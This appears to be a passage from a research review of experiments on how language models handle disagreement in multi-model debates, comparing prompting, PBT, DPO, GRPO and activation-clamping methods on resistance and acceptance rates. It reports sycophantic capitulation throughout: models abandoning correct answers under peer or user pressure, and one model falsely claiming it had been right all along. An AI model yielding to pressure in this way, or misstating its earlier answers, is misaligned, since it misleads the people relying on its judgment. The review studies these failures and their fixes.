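| Empowered Persona | The model should act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | The model should reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | The model should switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | The model should work through the question step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

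The first five methods demand an immediate answer. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against acceptance for these five and the plain prompt, the six points fell close to a downward line on each dataset. The line accounted for 88% of the variation (R²) on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. A line through six averages can fit well by chance, so it's more convincing that the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two datasets.

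In Devil's Advocate, a peer who gave the right answer among three wrong ones reduced conformity on MMLU by 7.5 points, but a peer who merely added another wrong answer had no clear effect on resistance. The models seem to have benefited from hearing the right answer from someone else, rather than from seeing the group divided.

Reasoning first can do better than the line because it adds information. A model that works out an answer step by step may find its original answer less plausible or the peer's answer more plausible, and these changes tend to favor the correct answer if the working is sound. Hussain and Nielbo divided the 57 MMLU subjects into 20 where a model can typically derive the answer, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, and 37 that mostly test recall.

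| Subjects | Resistance, plain prompt | Resistance, reasoning first | Acceptance, plain prompt | Acceptance, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Recall | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

Reasoning helped only on the derivable subjects. The models were less accurate on these than on the others (66.0% against 79.2%), so easier questions don't explain the gain. On GPQA, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered acceptance by 10.0, much as an ordinary instruction does. A scientist could work out the answers to GPQA questions, but these models averaged only 36.9% on them, and a failed derivation doesn't help a model judge a peer.

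This evidence is only suggestive. The 95% interval for the gain in acceptance runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. Hussain and Nielbo also divided the subjects after seeing that reasoning helped on some datasets and not on others. A rater who knew only the written criterion agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects, so it is unlikely that they sorted the subjects to fit the results, deliberately or by accident. However, nobody has repeated the result on a new dataset.

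The correlation of −0.92 between accuracy in a subject and conformity fits the same explanation. Part of the correlation comes from lucky guesses, which count as correct answers although the model has no reason to keep them. To separate these out, Hussain and Nielbo looked at correct answers that a model had also kept when a single peer disagreed. On MMLU, four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of those answers and 73.4% of the other correct answers. Models thus give up weakly held answers much more readily than strongly held ones, as a comparison of plausibilities would predict, but four peers still overturn some of the strongly held ones.

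### Does PBT escape the trade-off?

PBT raised both rates in the two Llama models and raised the sum of the two rates in Mistral-7B. These results can be consistent with Hussain and Nielbo's line, because they tested prompts and none of their methods changed a model's weights. They argue that an instruction can't make a model selective, because a wrong peer and a right one look the same within the conversation. That holds only if the model already makes good use of its own knowledge. If it doesn't, training could improve both rates without new information, by teaching the model to consult what it already knows.

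The starting scores suggest that this was the situation. A model that tossed a coin to decide whether to switch would have resistance and acceptance rates that add up to 100%. Before PBT, the totals for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were about 91% and 86%, so both models did worse than a coin toss. PBT raised the totals by 21 to 36 points. The low starting totals partly reflect replies that gave neither the model's answer nor the peer's, so some of the improvement may just come from fewer such replies. None of Hussain and Nielbo's five immediate prompts raised the total by more than about 2 points on any dataset.

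These numbers come from different models, questions and forms of pressure, so they are only evidence that training *can* do something that the prompts didn't. Training and testing the same models with several datasets would be more informative. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* comes close to that. Ma and colleagues used DPO on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate versions to keep a correct answer when a user objected, to correct a wrong answer when shown a relevant passage, and to do both.

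Joint training sometimes worked very well. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, it cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers by 46.9 points and raised its rate of correction by 13.5 points. But it improved both behaviours in only 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The worst results came from Qwen3-8B, which had given up only 17% of its correct answers before training, compared with 50% to 74% for the other three models. After joint training, it gave up more correct answers than before on three of the four datasets.

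A model that starts out agreeing with almost everyone has plenty of room to improve on both rates. Before training, all three PBT models lost at least 45% of their correct answers. The gains may be much smaller in a newer model that has already learned to keep its answers when challenged.

Ma and colleagues also found that yielding under pressure and updating on evidence involve many of the same neurons, which may explain why the two behaviours are hard to separate. They identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two groups shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Training that weakens one behaviour is therefore likely to disturb the other.

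A more elaborate reward may help. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built 800 groups of examples, each with a question and two passages that support opposite positions. A user who claims some authority always pushes the same position, whichever passage the model has read. Their version of GRPO gives separate rewards for ignoring the user and for following the passage, so a model that never changes its position loses reward when the passage changes. The researchers report that five base models improved at both. The trained models were also up to 17 points less likely to adopt a wrong answer planted in the question, a form of pressure that the training didn't include.

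This is encouraging, although the study's main scores don't translate into resistance (keeping right answers) and acceptance (correcting wrong ones). Mohsin and colleagues used a language model to judge whether two responses agree or contradict each other, and half of their topics had no outside standard of correctness. Their results do show that a two-sided reward can make a model more responsive to evidence and less responsive to authority.

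### When the same disagreement is evidence or pressure

In the training experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Mohsin and colleagues, pressure is a user's objection or claim to authority and evidence is a passage of text, so a model could learn to tell them apart by appearance. In *Resist and Update* (July 2026), Yang and Yeung designed a test to prevent this. The same disagreement counts as evidence or pressure depending only on the speaker's reliability, which is stated in the prompt.

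Each problem has a hidden state with two equally likely values. The prompt gives the model clues and states how strongly each one favours one value, so the researchers can compute the exact probability by multiplying odds, as in the formula above. A user then disagrees with the model. The disagreement counts as another clue if the user is reliable, but if the user is no better than chance, it multiplies the odds by 1 and should change nothing. Resisting means keeping the answer the model gave without the pressure, and updating means moving to the answer the evidence now supports. These scores therefore measure agreement with the evidence in the prompt and require no outside knowledge.

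The stated reliability of whoever disagreed had surprisingly little effect on untrained models. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, changed its answer 60% of the time when an expert disagreed and 54% of the time when a user described as no better than chance disagreed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B changed its answer 92% of the time in both cases.

Yang and Yeung then compared several ways of fixing this in the 7-billion-parameter model.

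| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Resist-only fine-tuning, tested on new phrasings | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Activation clamp, two runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Activation clamp, one run | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The resist-only result shows why tests of transfer should measure whether a model accepts good evidence as well as whether it resists pressure. The researchers fine-tuned the model to ignore pressure, then tested it on three families of phrasing that they had kept out of training. It resisted every time, which would count as perfect transfer to unfamiliar language if resistance were the only measure. But the model also ignored 99% of the evidence that should have changed its answer. It had apparently learned never to change its mind, so the new phrasing made no difference.

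PBT's resist-only controls on trivia showed a milder version of the same problem. The difference may come from the task. Answers in Yang and Yeung's test have a fixed format and depend only on the prompt, so training can easily teach the model to repeat its earlier answer.

Yang and Yeung report that fine-tuning on both kinds of example avoided the collapse on familiar material, but only when the training data spelled out both targets, and that the model showed signs of having memorised the templates. Memorisation would be a serious problem for balanced training, since a model could appear to distinguish evidence from pressure when it was only recognising the form of the sentence. But their main comparison gives no scores for this version, so it is difficult to judge how much it memorised or how badly it would do on new phrasings. PBT's dialogues come from two language models and vary more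 than a set of templates, which may make memorisation less likely.

The paper's own method changes the model's internal activity while it answers, and its two-run form needs no training. The method first runs the model on a version of the prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence left in. It then runs the original prompt and, in a few late layers, replaces the internal signal that carries the answer with the one from the first run. This clamp scored 1.00 on both measures across 300 problems. It also worked in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it removed every capitulation in a test with ordinary multiple-choice questions.

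The perfect scores partly reflect how the method works, since resisting means giving the same answer as without the pressure, and the clamp copies that answer from a run without the pressure. Whoever writes the cleaned prompt must also already know which parts are pressure and which are evidence. That's easy when a template separates them, but telling them apart is most of the difficulty in a real debate, where a peer's argument may contain both. A single-run version, which replaces the cleaned prompt with a small trained component, resisted 73% of the time on a test of 50 problems. Yang and Yeung present the two-run method as an upper limit and tested only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

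### Where the balance should carry over

If a trained model does switch whenever the peer's answer seems more likely than its own, both rates depend on the same ability, which is ranking a right answer above a wrong one. The model resists when it ranks its own right answer above the peer's wrong one, and accepts when it ranks the peer's right answer above its own wrong one.

The balance should therefore carry over to subjects where the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, even if it couldn't have produced the right ones by itself, and fail on subjects where it can't tell them apart. A model that ranks right and wrong answers at random has resistance and acceptance of 50% each. If it starts with 70 right answers out of 100, and a peer contradicts every answer and is right whenever the model is wrong, the model loses 35 right answers and gains 15. Consistent with this, Ashkinaze and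 colleagues found that models without such training made the best use of outside claims on the datasets where their own first answers were most accurate.

Besides low accuracy, another danger is popular misconceptions, which are harder for the model than obscure facts because it may find the false answer much more plausible than the true one and confidently keep or adopt it. A persuader could exploit this by choosing the most believable false answer. Conversely, when a peer uses new information to make a good argument for an answer the model considers unlikely, the model will benefit only if the argument makes that answer seem more likely.

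The rule also implies that changing the peer matters less than changing the subject, because the rule doesn't depend on who the peer is. A model that follows it should cope with an unfamiliar peer whose answers are about as believable as those in training. It should also gain little from learning that one peer has a much better record than another.

A fall in accuracy on a new subject could therefore mean that the model has stopped comparing the answers, or that it still compares them but lacks the knowledge to rank them correctly. Measuring the plausibility the model assigns to each answer on the new subject would distinguish these cases. If the model still ranks the right answer higher but doesn't act on that ranking, the training has failed to transfer.

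## New debate partners and a changed turn order

A model that judges answers only by how plausible they seem should do about equally well with any partner of similar ability, no matter who speaks first. Models that haven't been trained when to accept persuasion fall far short of this. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-70B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the team's accuracy on trivia was 8.7 points lower when one model started than when the other did.

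### Why the first speaker is at a disadvantage

These debates have at most four turns:

1. Model A answers alone.
2. Model B answers alone, without seeing A's answer.
3. A reads B's answer and replies.
4. B reads A's reply and replies.

The debate ends as soon as the two models agree. Suppose A is right and B is wrong. If A gives in at turn 3, the debate ends on the wrong answer before B has to read and respond to A's case for the right one. The model that speaks first is therefore the first to come under pressure to change its answer.

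If the first speaker always gave in, the team's final answer would be the second speaker's opening answer. A team of a strong and a weak model would then do only as well as whichever model spoke second.

The rates from the balanced trivia test give a rough estimate of the effect's size. Untrained Llama-3.1-70B gives up 45.5% of its right answers when challenged. If it speaks first, it faces that risk on every question where its partner is wrong, but if it speaks second, it faces the risk only when Llama-3.1-8B has already rejected the right answer, which happens about 41% of the time. Its chance of losing a right answer is then 0.41 × 45.5%, or about 19%.

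| Llama-3.1-70B, right, against a wrong Llama-3.1-8B | Loses its answer when speaking first | Loses its answer when speaking second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.5% | 18.5% | 27 points |
| PBT | 19.6% | 8.0% | 12 points |

PBT shrinks the difference because the model gives up fewer right answers in either position. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the attacks in the balanced test came from models instructed to persuade, while the team debates used open-ended prompts with no guidance on handling disagreement.

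### Trivia teams

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran the team debates on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They kept Llama-3.1-8B untrained and varied only the version of Llama-3.1-70B and the turn order. They measured the effect of turn order as a share of the difference between the two untrained models' solo accuracies, so 100% would mean that accuracy fell to the weaker model's level. The share was 82.1% with the untrained 70B model, 50.8% with the accept-only version and 17.8% with PBT. The untrained pair was close to the extreme case in which the second speaker's opening answer always wins.

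These percentages are best read as rough estimates, because the paper describes them both as the gap between the two orders and as the drop from the 70B model's solo score. For PBT, it gives a drop of 2.1 points from the solo score. The two descriptions match only if the team in its better order scores the same as the 70B model alone.

PBT raised average accuracy over both turn orders from 71.7% to about 74%. The untrained 70B model alone scored 73.1% on 1,000 TriviaQA questions in the paper's "Are you sure?" test. The average untrained team did slightly worse than its stronger member would have done alone, and the PBT team did about a point better. Most of PBT's benefit here came from preventing a weak partner from lowering the team's accuracy.

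The accept-only result shows why order dependence is hard to interpret without also considering accuracy. Accept-only training lowered the 70B model's resistance, which should have made the order matter more, but the gap between turn orders shrank. One likely reason is that the training also lowered the model's solo accuracy to 65.2%, only 3.6 points above the untrained 8B model's 61.6%, so it mattered less which model's answer prevailed.

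Resist-only training had the worst effect on the team. The 70B model's solo accuracy fell to an average of 43.9%, well below that of its supposedly weaker partner, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points across the three training runs. In some runs the model had learned to refuse to answer. In debates it always disagreed, sometimes without offering an answer of its own, and it rarely accepted its partner's corrections. It therefore hurt the team both by starting with poor answers and by rarely improving them. A model that never changed its mind and kept its original 73% accuracy might be a much better teammate, but the experiment didn't produce one.

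Team accuracy also depends on how well the trained model persuades its partner, which the resistance and acceptance rates don't measure. The PBT model repeated itself in 11 of 20 sampled conversations with the untrained 8B model. When asked for the first name of the landlord of the Nag's Head in a British sitcom, it rejected its partner's answer, "Denzil", repeated "Mike" and claimed 100% confidence. On another question, the 8B model switched from a wrong answer to the runner Steve Cram, then claimed to have been right all along. With a partner less easily persuaded by repetition, the team might have disagreed more often and scored lower.

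### The same teams on commonsense questions

The StrategyQA test used a new subject and a new format. The questions have yes-or-no answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues prompted each model to reason step by step, state its confidence and take its partner's answer into account, and they averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the mean accuracy of the two team members before and after discussion.

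| Llama-3.1-70B version | First speaker | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8B | 71.3% | 78.5% | 7.2 |
| Untrained | 70B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| PBT | 8B | 70.7% | 77.7% | 7.0 |
| PBT | 70B | 71.3% | 78.5% | 7.2 |

PBT reduced the gap between the two orders from 5.3 points to 0.8. Some of the original gap was noise, because the untrained team's average differed by 1.3 points between the orders before either model had read anything. Comparing the gains from discussion avoids this problem, and by that measure the order made a difference of about 4 points without PBT and 0.2 with it.

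The stability from PBT carried over to the new subject, but the best score did not improve. With the 8B model speaking first, the untrained team reached 78.5%, and the PBT team matched it. Anyone who already knew which model was weaker could have let it speak first and got the same result without training. PBT is more useful when nobody knows which partner is stronger, or when the stronger partner varies from question to question.

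Discussion helped much more here than on trivia, even without PBT. The yes-or-no format is probably part of the reason, since a model that abandons a wrong answer must switch to the right one, while on trivia it may switch to another wrong name. The second round of step-by-step reasoning may also have helped by itself, but no control had each model try again without a partner. The team tests report only accuracy, so they don't show how much of the added stability came from resisting wrong answers and how much from accepting right ones.

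### Pairings that PBT's tests left out

Every PBT team paired a strong trained model with a weak untrained one from the same family, and the weak model had also supplied training dialogues. Testing several other pairings would give us more evidence about transfer.

The hardest case is probably a trained weak model paired with an untrained strong one. Debate does the most damage when the strong model speaks first, and training the weak model doesn't stop the strong one from switching to its partner's answer at turn 3. If only one model can be trained, the stronger one is the better choice because it has more right answers that it could abandon.

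Turn order should affect two trained models less than two untrained ones. If both compare the answers by plausibility and rank them the same way, they will settle on the same answer whoever starts. If each finds its own answer more likely, they will still disagree when the debate ends. In teams of three or more, several peers may also agree on a wrong answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a model from another family, Mistral-7B, but never put it on a team.

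Later methods that train models on debate fill some of these gaps, but they mostly use simultaneous turns. Each model answers alone, then all of them read the others' answers and revise at the same time. Because no model revises first, these methods avoid the problem of turn order and don't show whether training solves it.

### Learning from the group's majority

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model debate each question for two rounds. Their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), treats final replies that agree with the majority as good examples and the others as bad ones, so it needs no answer key. Training with DPO, or with a related method that uses single labelled replies instead of pairs, generally worked better than imitation or GRPO.

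The study trained open Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. After DPO on debates about MATH, a set of competition problems, the majority answer among three copies of Llama-8B was correct 59.7% of the time, up from 32.8%. But a single copy answering alone also improved, from 22.9% to 46.0%. Much of the team's gain therefore came from better mathematics rather than better discussion.

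An ablation separates the two more clearly. Samanta and colleagues trained some versions with the peers' answers in the prompt and some without, then tested both in debates on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The table shows how much the average copy improved on its first answer after reading the others' answers.

| Model | Gain from reading peers, trained without their answers | Gain from reading peers, trained with their answers |
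|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Phi-4B | −0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Llama-8B | 2.2 points | 3.5 points |

Seeing peers' answers in training increased the gain from reading peers by 1.3 to 1.9 points. The effect is small but appears in all three models, which suggests that models learn something from seeing other answers that they don't learn from practicing on the questions alone. The versions trained with peers' answers also gave slightly better first answers, which accounts for roughly half of their final advantage.

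Using the majority answer as the label is a weakness if the aim is balance. In one debate from the paper, three untrained copies of a model are asked when a couple must leave home to catch a flight. They first answer 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm, and 5 pm is right. After reading the others' responses, the first copy switches to 9 pm, so the majority is now wrong, and MACA's rule treats the copy that correctly kept its answer as a bad example. Samanta and colleagues report that trained models overcome such cases, presumably because the majority is right often enough to outweigh them. With GRPO, majority labels worked about as well as true answers for Llama-8B teams, slightly worse on MATH (44.8% against 48.6%) and slightly better on GSM8K (84.2% against 83.2%).

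Their main results include accuracy and agreement, but not how often models resist wrong peers or accept right ones. Unanimous agreement among three Qwen-2B copies on GSM8K rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Better reasoning could explain the increase, but so could models learning to follow the majority.

The evidence for transfer to new subjects is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. After training on three mathematics datasets, Qwen-2B gained 16.3 points on GPQA, but it started at 0.5%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer within the 256-token limit. The trained model still scored below chance. Llama-3B's gain of up to 11.6 points on commonsense questions is more convincing, since it started at 53.0%. Both results seem to come from a model answering alone, so they are evidence about reasoning on new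 subjects, not about debating them.

### Learning from its own disagreements

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs only one model and an answer key. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The program picks two of them and presents one as the model's earlier answer and the other as another agent's solution. The model then examines the conflict and answers again. It receives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The same reward applies to the original solutions, so the model practises solving and debating together.

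In the version that worked best overall, the two solutions give the most common answer and the second most common one, in random order. Liu and colleagues randomised the order so that the model could not succeed by always choosing the solution in a particular position. Random ordering also means that when exactly one of the two answers is right, the model is correct to keep its own answer about half the time and to give it up the other half.

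The comparison models were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but only on solving problems alone. Liu and colleagues tested teams of five copies of a model on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The table compares the majority vote on the first answers with the majority vote after one round of debate.

| Model | Solving alone: vote, then debate | Self-debate: vote, then debate |
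|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 32.8%, 33.6% | 34.1%, 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (2025) | 52.8%, 52.9% | 54.2%, 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (2025) | 54.2%, 53.6% | 56.7%, 61.6% |

Models trained to solve problems alone gained almost nothing from debate, while the 8B model gained 4.9 points over its own vote after self-debate training. Extra computation doesn't explain the difference, because the 4B model still reached 55.8% after a shorter run of self-debate training that used fewer resources than the comparison.

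Liu and colleagues also explain mathematically why merely reading other answers isn't enough. They treat each model as keeping a running count of evidence for every possible answer. Its belief in the right answer, p, is that answer's share of the total. Each round adds the peers' votes and the results of the model's own critique of their arguments. On average, p then changes as follows:

change in p = [δ + v(q − p)] / (S + C)

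Here q is the peers' average belief in the right answer, v is the total weight of their votes, S is the evidence so far and C is the amount that the round adds. δ measures how much more the model's critique favours the right answer than its existing belief does. Liu and colleagues focus on copies of one model, for which q equals p on average. The votes then don't shift beliefs in any particular direction, so only δ can improve an individual copy's answers. Since S grows with every round, the same δ adds less each time, which fits their finding that accuracy usually peaks early and then declines.

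The formula also describes PBT's uneven teams. If the stronger model's belief in the right answer is 0.75 and the weaker model's is 0.6, the vote term for the stronger model is −0.15v. Reading the weaker model's response lowers the stronger model's expected accuracy unless the weaker model's critique is good enough to compensate. The first speaker incurs that loss before the second speaker has read anything.

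Liu and colleagues counted the answers that the 4B model changed after one round, which is the closest available measure of resistance and acceptance for any of these debate-trained models. Changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%, and those from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%. These appear to be shares of all answers, because they subtract one from the other. If so, dividing them by the shares of answers that were initially right and wrong, both close to half, gives the approximate rates at which right answers were abandoned and wrong ones corrected.

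| Qwen3-4B-Base | Resistance (estimate) | Acceptance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to solve alone | 94% | 11% |
| Self-debate training | 96% | 20% |

The estimates include questions on which the peers agreed with the model, and some of the corrections may come from rechecking alone. They still suggest that this model had a different problem from PBT's models, which began by giving up far too many right answers. This model already kept nearly all of its right answers and needed to accept more corrections. Self-debate training improved both rates on average, but harmful changes rose from 0.7% to 1.5% on AIME 2025, one of the four test sets.

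Debate still lowered accuracy on MATH500, the easiest of the four sets, where the trained 4B model's team fell from 87.0% to 85.9% after one round. In the example that Liu and colleagues examined, wrong solutions averaged about 7,100 tokens and right ones about 2,200, and more copies of the model switched to the wrong answer as the debate went on. They suspect that long wrong solutions dominate what the models read. If so, training on one competing solution at a time did not fully prepare the model for a prompt in which most of the text comes from wrong solutions.

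### Training the partners together

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and Guo, 2025) trains several models together with reinforcement learning. The models answer a question independently and then discuss it over several turns. A verifier scores the final answer and the discussion, with extra reward for contributions that correct or persuade. The paper reports that training models individually does not produce effective collaboration, while joint training improves it and carries over to unseen domains.

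This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the self-debate results, where training a single model was enough. Self-debate training updates only one model, but the prompt still contains a competing solution. The comparison models, which were trained without one, gained almost nothing from debate, much as Park and colleagues would predict.

Joint training could make transfer to new partners harder, because models that learn together can come to rely on each other's habits. For example, a model might learn to give in whenever its partner insists if that partner has learned to insist only when it is right. This habit would be harmful with a partner that insists on everything. Testing the same partners on new domains wouldn't reveal the problem, so the claim about unseen domains doesn't establish how the models would work with new partners.

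### Larger and mixed teams

The tests of PBT, MACA and self-debate training differ in how far the partners depart from those in training.

| Method | Partners in training | Teams in the test | What the team tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBT | Pairs of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy in both orders |
| MACA | Three copies of one model | Three copies | Accuracy and agreement |
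| Self-debate | One competing solution by the same model | Three, five or seven copies; mixed teams of five | Accuracy; right and wrong changes for one model |

Self-debate training carried over well to larger teams. During training, the model faced only one competing solution at a time, but teams of seven 4B copies gained 6.1 points from debate, compared with 1.1 points for copies trained to solve problems alone. The advantage also held when each copy saw only some of the others, when a central copy combined all the answers, and when the copies were given new prompts to reflect or to verify their work.

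Each added copy of a model contributes less independent judgement than a separate, independent model would. Liu and colleagues estimate that N models whose answers have a correlation of ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five copies are worth about 1.7 independent models and seven about 1.75. Discussion makes the copies' answers more alike, so the value of a final vote falls further with each round. Partners from other model families would probably make more varied mistakes, which is one reason to want training that works with those partners.

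Liu and colleagues tried four mixed teams of five, built from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-3B. The two most informative comparisons are these:

| Team | Vote | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 4B models, all trained to solve alone | 52.8% | 52.9% | 0.1 |
| Three 4B models with self-debate training, two trained to solve alone | 54.0% | 56.9% | 2.9 |
| Three 4B and two 3B models, all trained to solve alone | 49.9% | 52.4% | 2.5 |
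| Three 4B and two 3B models, all with self-debate training | 50.4% | 55.4% | 5.0 |

The second row is the best evidence here that a debate-trained model can work with partners that lack its training. The team gained 2.9 points from debate, nearly as much as the 3.5 points gained by five copies with self-debate training. In the fourth row, the models also had partners of a different size and generation, and the gain was twice that of the same mixture without self-debate training. Some of these differences may be noise because two of the four test sets, AIME 2024 and 2025, contain only 30 problems each.

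These partners are still fairly similar models. All of them belong to the Qwen family and were trained on the same kind of mathematics problems, and models with self-debate training are the majority in every mixed team they join. In a team built by someone else, a trained model would often be the only one with such training, and its untrained partners might agree on a wrong answer. The MACA paper tests only teams made of copies of the same model and leaves teams of different models to future work.

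Self-debate training had a smaller effect outside mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained models on commonsense questions, sentence completion, human preferences between chatbot replies, and a medical exam. Debate lowered the average accuracy of models trained to solve problems alone from 71.9% to 70.7%. It raised the average accuracy of models with self-debate training from 73.6% to 73.8%, compared with a gain of several points on mathematics. For the self-debate models, debate lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on sentence completion and 0.6 on human preferences, but raised it by 1.6 on the medical exam.

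## New subjects, and peers with a track record

The StrategyQA debates tested PBT on a new subject, but with a familiar partner. Two studies from 2025 trained models on a mixture of subjects. One also showed the model how its peers had answered earlier questions, giving it some basis for deciding whom to trust. Both improved results on new questions, but neither tested a trained model on a broad subject area entirely absent from its training.

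### A quiz with familiar players

In KAIROS, the benchmark by Song and colleagues, a model takes part in a quiz with three to six simulated players. It first answers each question alone. Song and colleagues sample several answers to estimate which options the model finds plausible, and use these estimates to choose what the peers will answer. In the scored round, the peers behave in one of three ways:

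- Support: they give the model's own answer, whether it is right or wrong.
- Hard opposition: they give a wrong answer that the model finds plausible.
- Easy opposition: they give the right answer if the model was wrong, and a less tempting wrong answer if it was right.

Only easy opposition measures acceptance as defined here. Under hard opposition, a model that starts with a wrong answer receives another wrong answer, so it has to find the right one without help.

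Before the scored round, the prompt shows four earlier questions with everyone's answers. The peers agreed with the model on none, some or all of them, and Song and colleagues call this share the trust level.

A record of agreement is good evidence about a peer only if the model is often right. Suppose the model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, and its peer is either a strong player with 90% accuracy or a weak one with 40%. Suppose also that the model and the peer make mistakes independently, spread evenly over the wrong options. The strong player would agree with the model on about 55% of questions and the weak one on 32%. Agreement in all four rounds therefore multiplies the odds that the peer is the strong player by (0.553/0.32)⁴, or about 9. If the model were only guessing, both players would agree with it 25% of the time, and the record would not help distinguish them.

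Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, did respond to the record before any training:

| Peers' behaviour now | What the rate measures | Never agreed before | Always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Right answers kept | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Hard opposition | Right answers kept | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Easy opposition | Right answers kept | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Easy opposition | Wrong answers corrected | 67.1% | 72.5% |
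| Support | Wrong answers corrected | 9.2% | 2.9% |

A good record made wrong peers much more persuasive and right peers slightly more so. Song and colleagues treat this as a bias. It is one in KAIROS, because they set a peer's record and its current behaviour independently, so a peer that always agreed before is no more likely to be right this time. In a real team, following a good record would often be sensible.

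The effect of the track record appeared in every model size, family and training method tested, so training did not remove it. Removing it would not have been a clear success either. A model that learns to ignore records because they are uninformative in training would be badly prepared for a team in which some members are better than others.

### New datasets in familiar categories

Song and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions and tested on 3,000. They drew the two sets from different collections but used the same four broad categories.

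| Category | Training collections | Test collections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | MathQA, Winogrande | BIG-Bench Hard, LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 |
| Knowledge | PopQA, SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA |
| Common sense and social life | Social-norms questions, Moral Stories | CommonsenseQA 2.0, Social IQa |
| Creativity | ProtoQA, RiddleSense | BrainTeaser, MacGyver |

Testing on new subjects is a larger change than testing on new questions from the same collection, as in PBT's balanced trivia test. A model trained on short facts about little-known people has to answer MMLU-Pro's professional questions on law or chemistry. LiveCodeBench, where the model predicts what a piece of code will output, is probably the closest to a new subject. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, may be less separate from the training data, because the description of that data mentions it too.

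All the questions are multiple choice, including those that originally had a different format. In the original MacGyver dataset, for example, models have to find inventive solutions to practical problems, but in KAIROS they only judge whether a problem can be solved.

### Training with and without peers

Song and colleagues trained five open models from 2024: Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B), Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For SFT, they trained each model to give the right answer after seeing the whole quiz, with the peers' answers and the history. They ran GRPO both with and without peers in the prompt. The most successful version let the model reason freely and based the reward on its final answer.

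They also tried two prompts without training. One told the model to be a confident, independent thinker, and the other asked it to reflect on its first answer. The table gives average accuracy over the five models and nine test sets, calculated from the separate results.

| Method | Alone | Among peers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 55.0% | 51.2% | −3.8 |
| Confident prompt | 59.9% | 52.4% | −7.5 |
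| Reflective prompt | 55.0% | 48.2% | −6.8 |
| SFT with peers | 53.3% | 44.3% | −9.0 |
| GRPO without peers | 67.0% | 56.7% | −10.3 |
| GRPO with peers | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 |

GRPO with peers gave by far the best accuracy in company, although the models still did worse there than alone. Some of that improvement comes simply from starting with more right answers. If a model's initial accuracy rises from p to p′ while its resistance R and acceptance A stay the same, the earlier formula gives:

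gain in final accuracy = (p′ − p)(R − A)

Song and colleagues report resistance of roughly 64% to 74%, depending on the model. If the untrained models average 70%, their acceptance must be about 28% to produce the accuracy in the first row. GRPO without peers raised solo accuracy by 12 points, which alone would raise accuracy among peers by about 5 points, and the actual gain was 5.5. This training seems to have made the models better at answering the questions without much changing how they treated their peers.

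With peers in the prompt, accuracy rose by 9.5 points, of which higher initial accuracy would account for about 4.4. So about half of the gain came from higher resistance or acceptance. These estimates are rough because the resistance and acceptance rates also depend on which questions the model gets right at first. The estimates agree with the smaller experiment by Samanta and colleagues, in which models also gained more from reading other answers if they had seen such answers in training.

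The reasoning format may also explain part of the improvement. The standard test prompt asks only for an answer, while GRPO trained the models to reason first. The confident prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's solo accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.1% to 63.4%. Confidence alone is unlikely to improve competition mathematics that much, so the prompt may have led the model to write out its working. It is hard to separate the effect of GRPO training from the effect of this extra working without testing an untrained model that reasons in the same format.

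### Why supervised training failed

SFT worked very well in the easy cases. Llama-3.2-3B's acceptance under easy opposition rose from 44.1% to 94.5%. Qwen2.5-7B went from keeping 81.0% of its right answers when peers supported it to keeping all of them. (That the untrained model dropped 19% of its right answers while everyone agreed with it is a reminder of how much noise a second attempt adds.)

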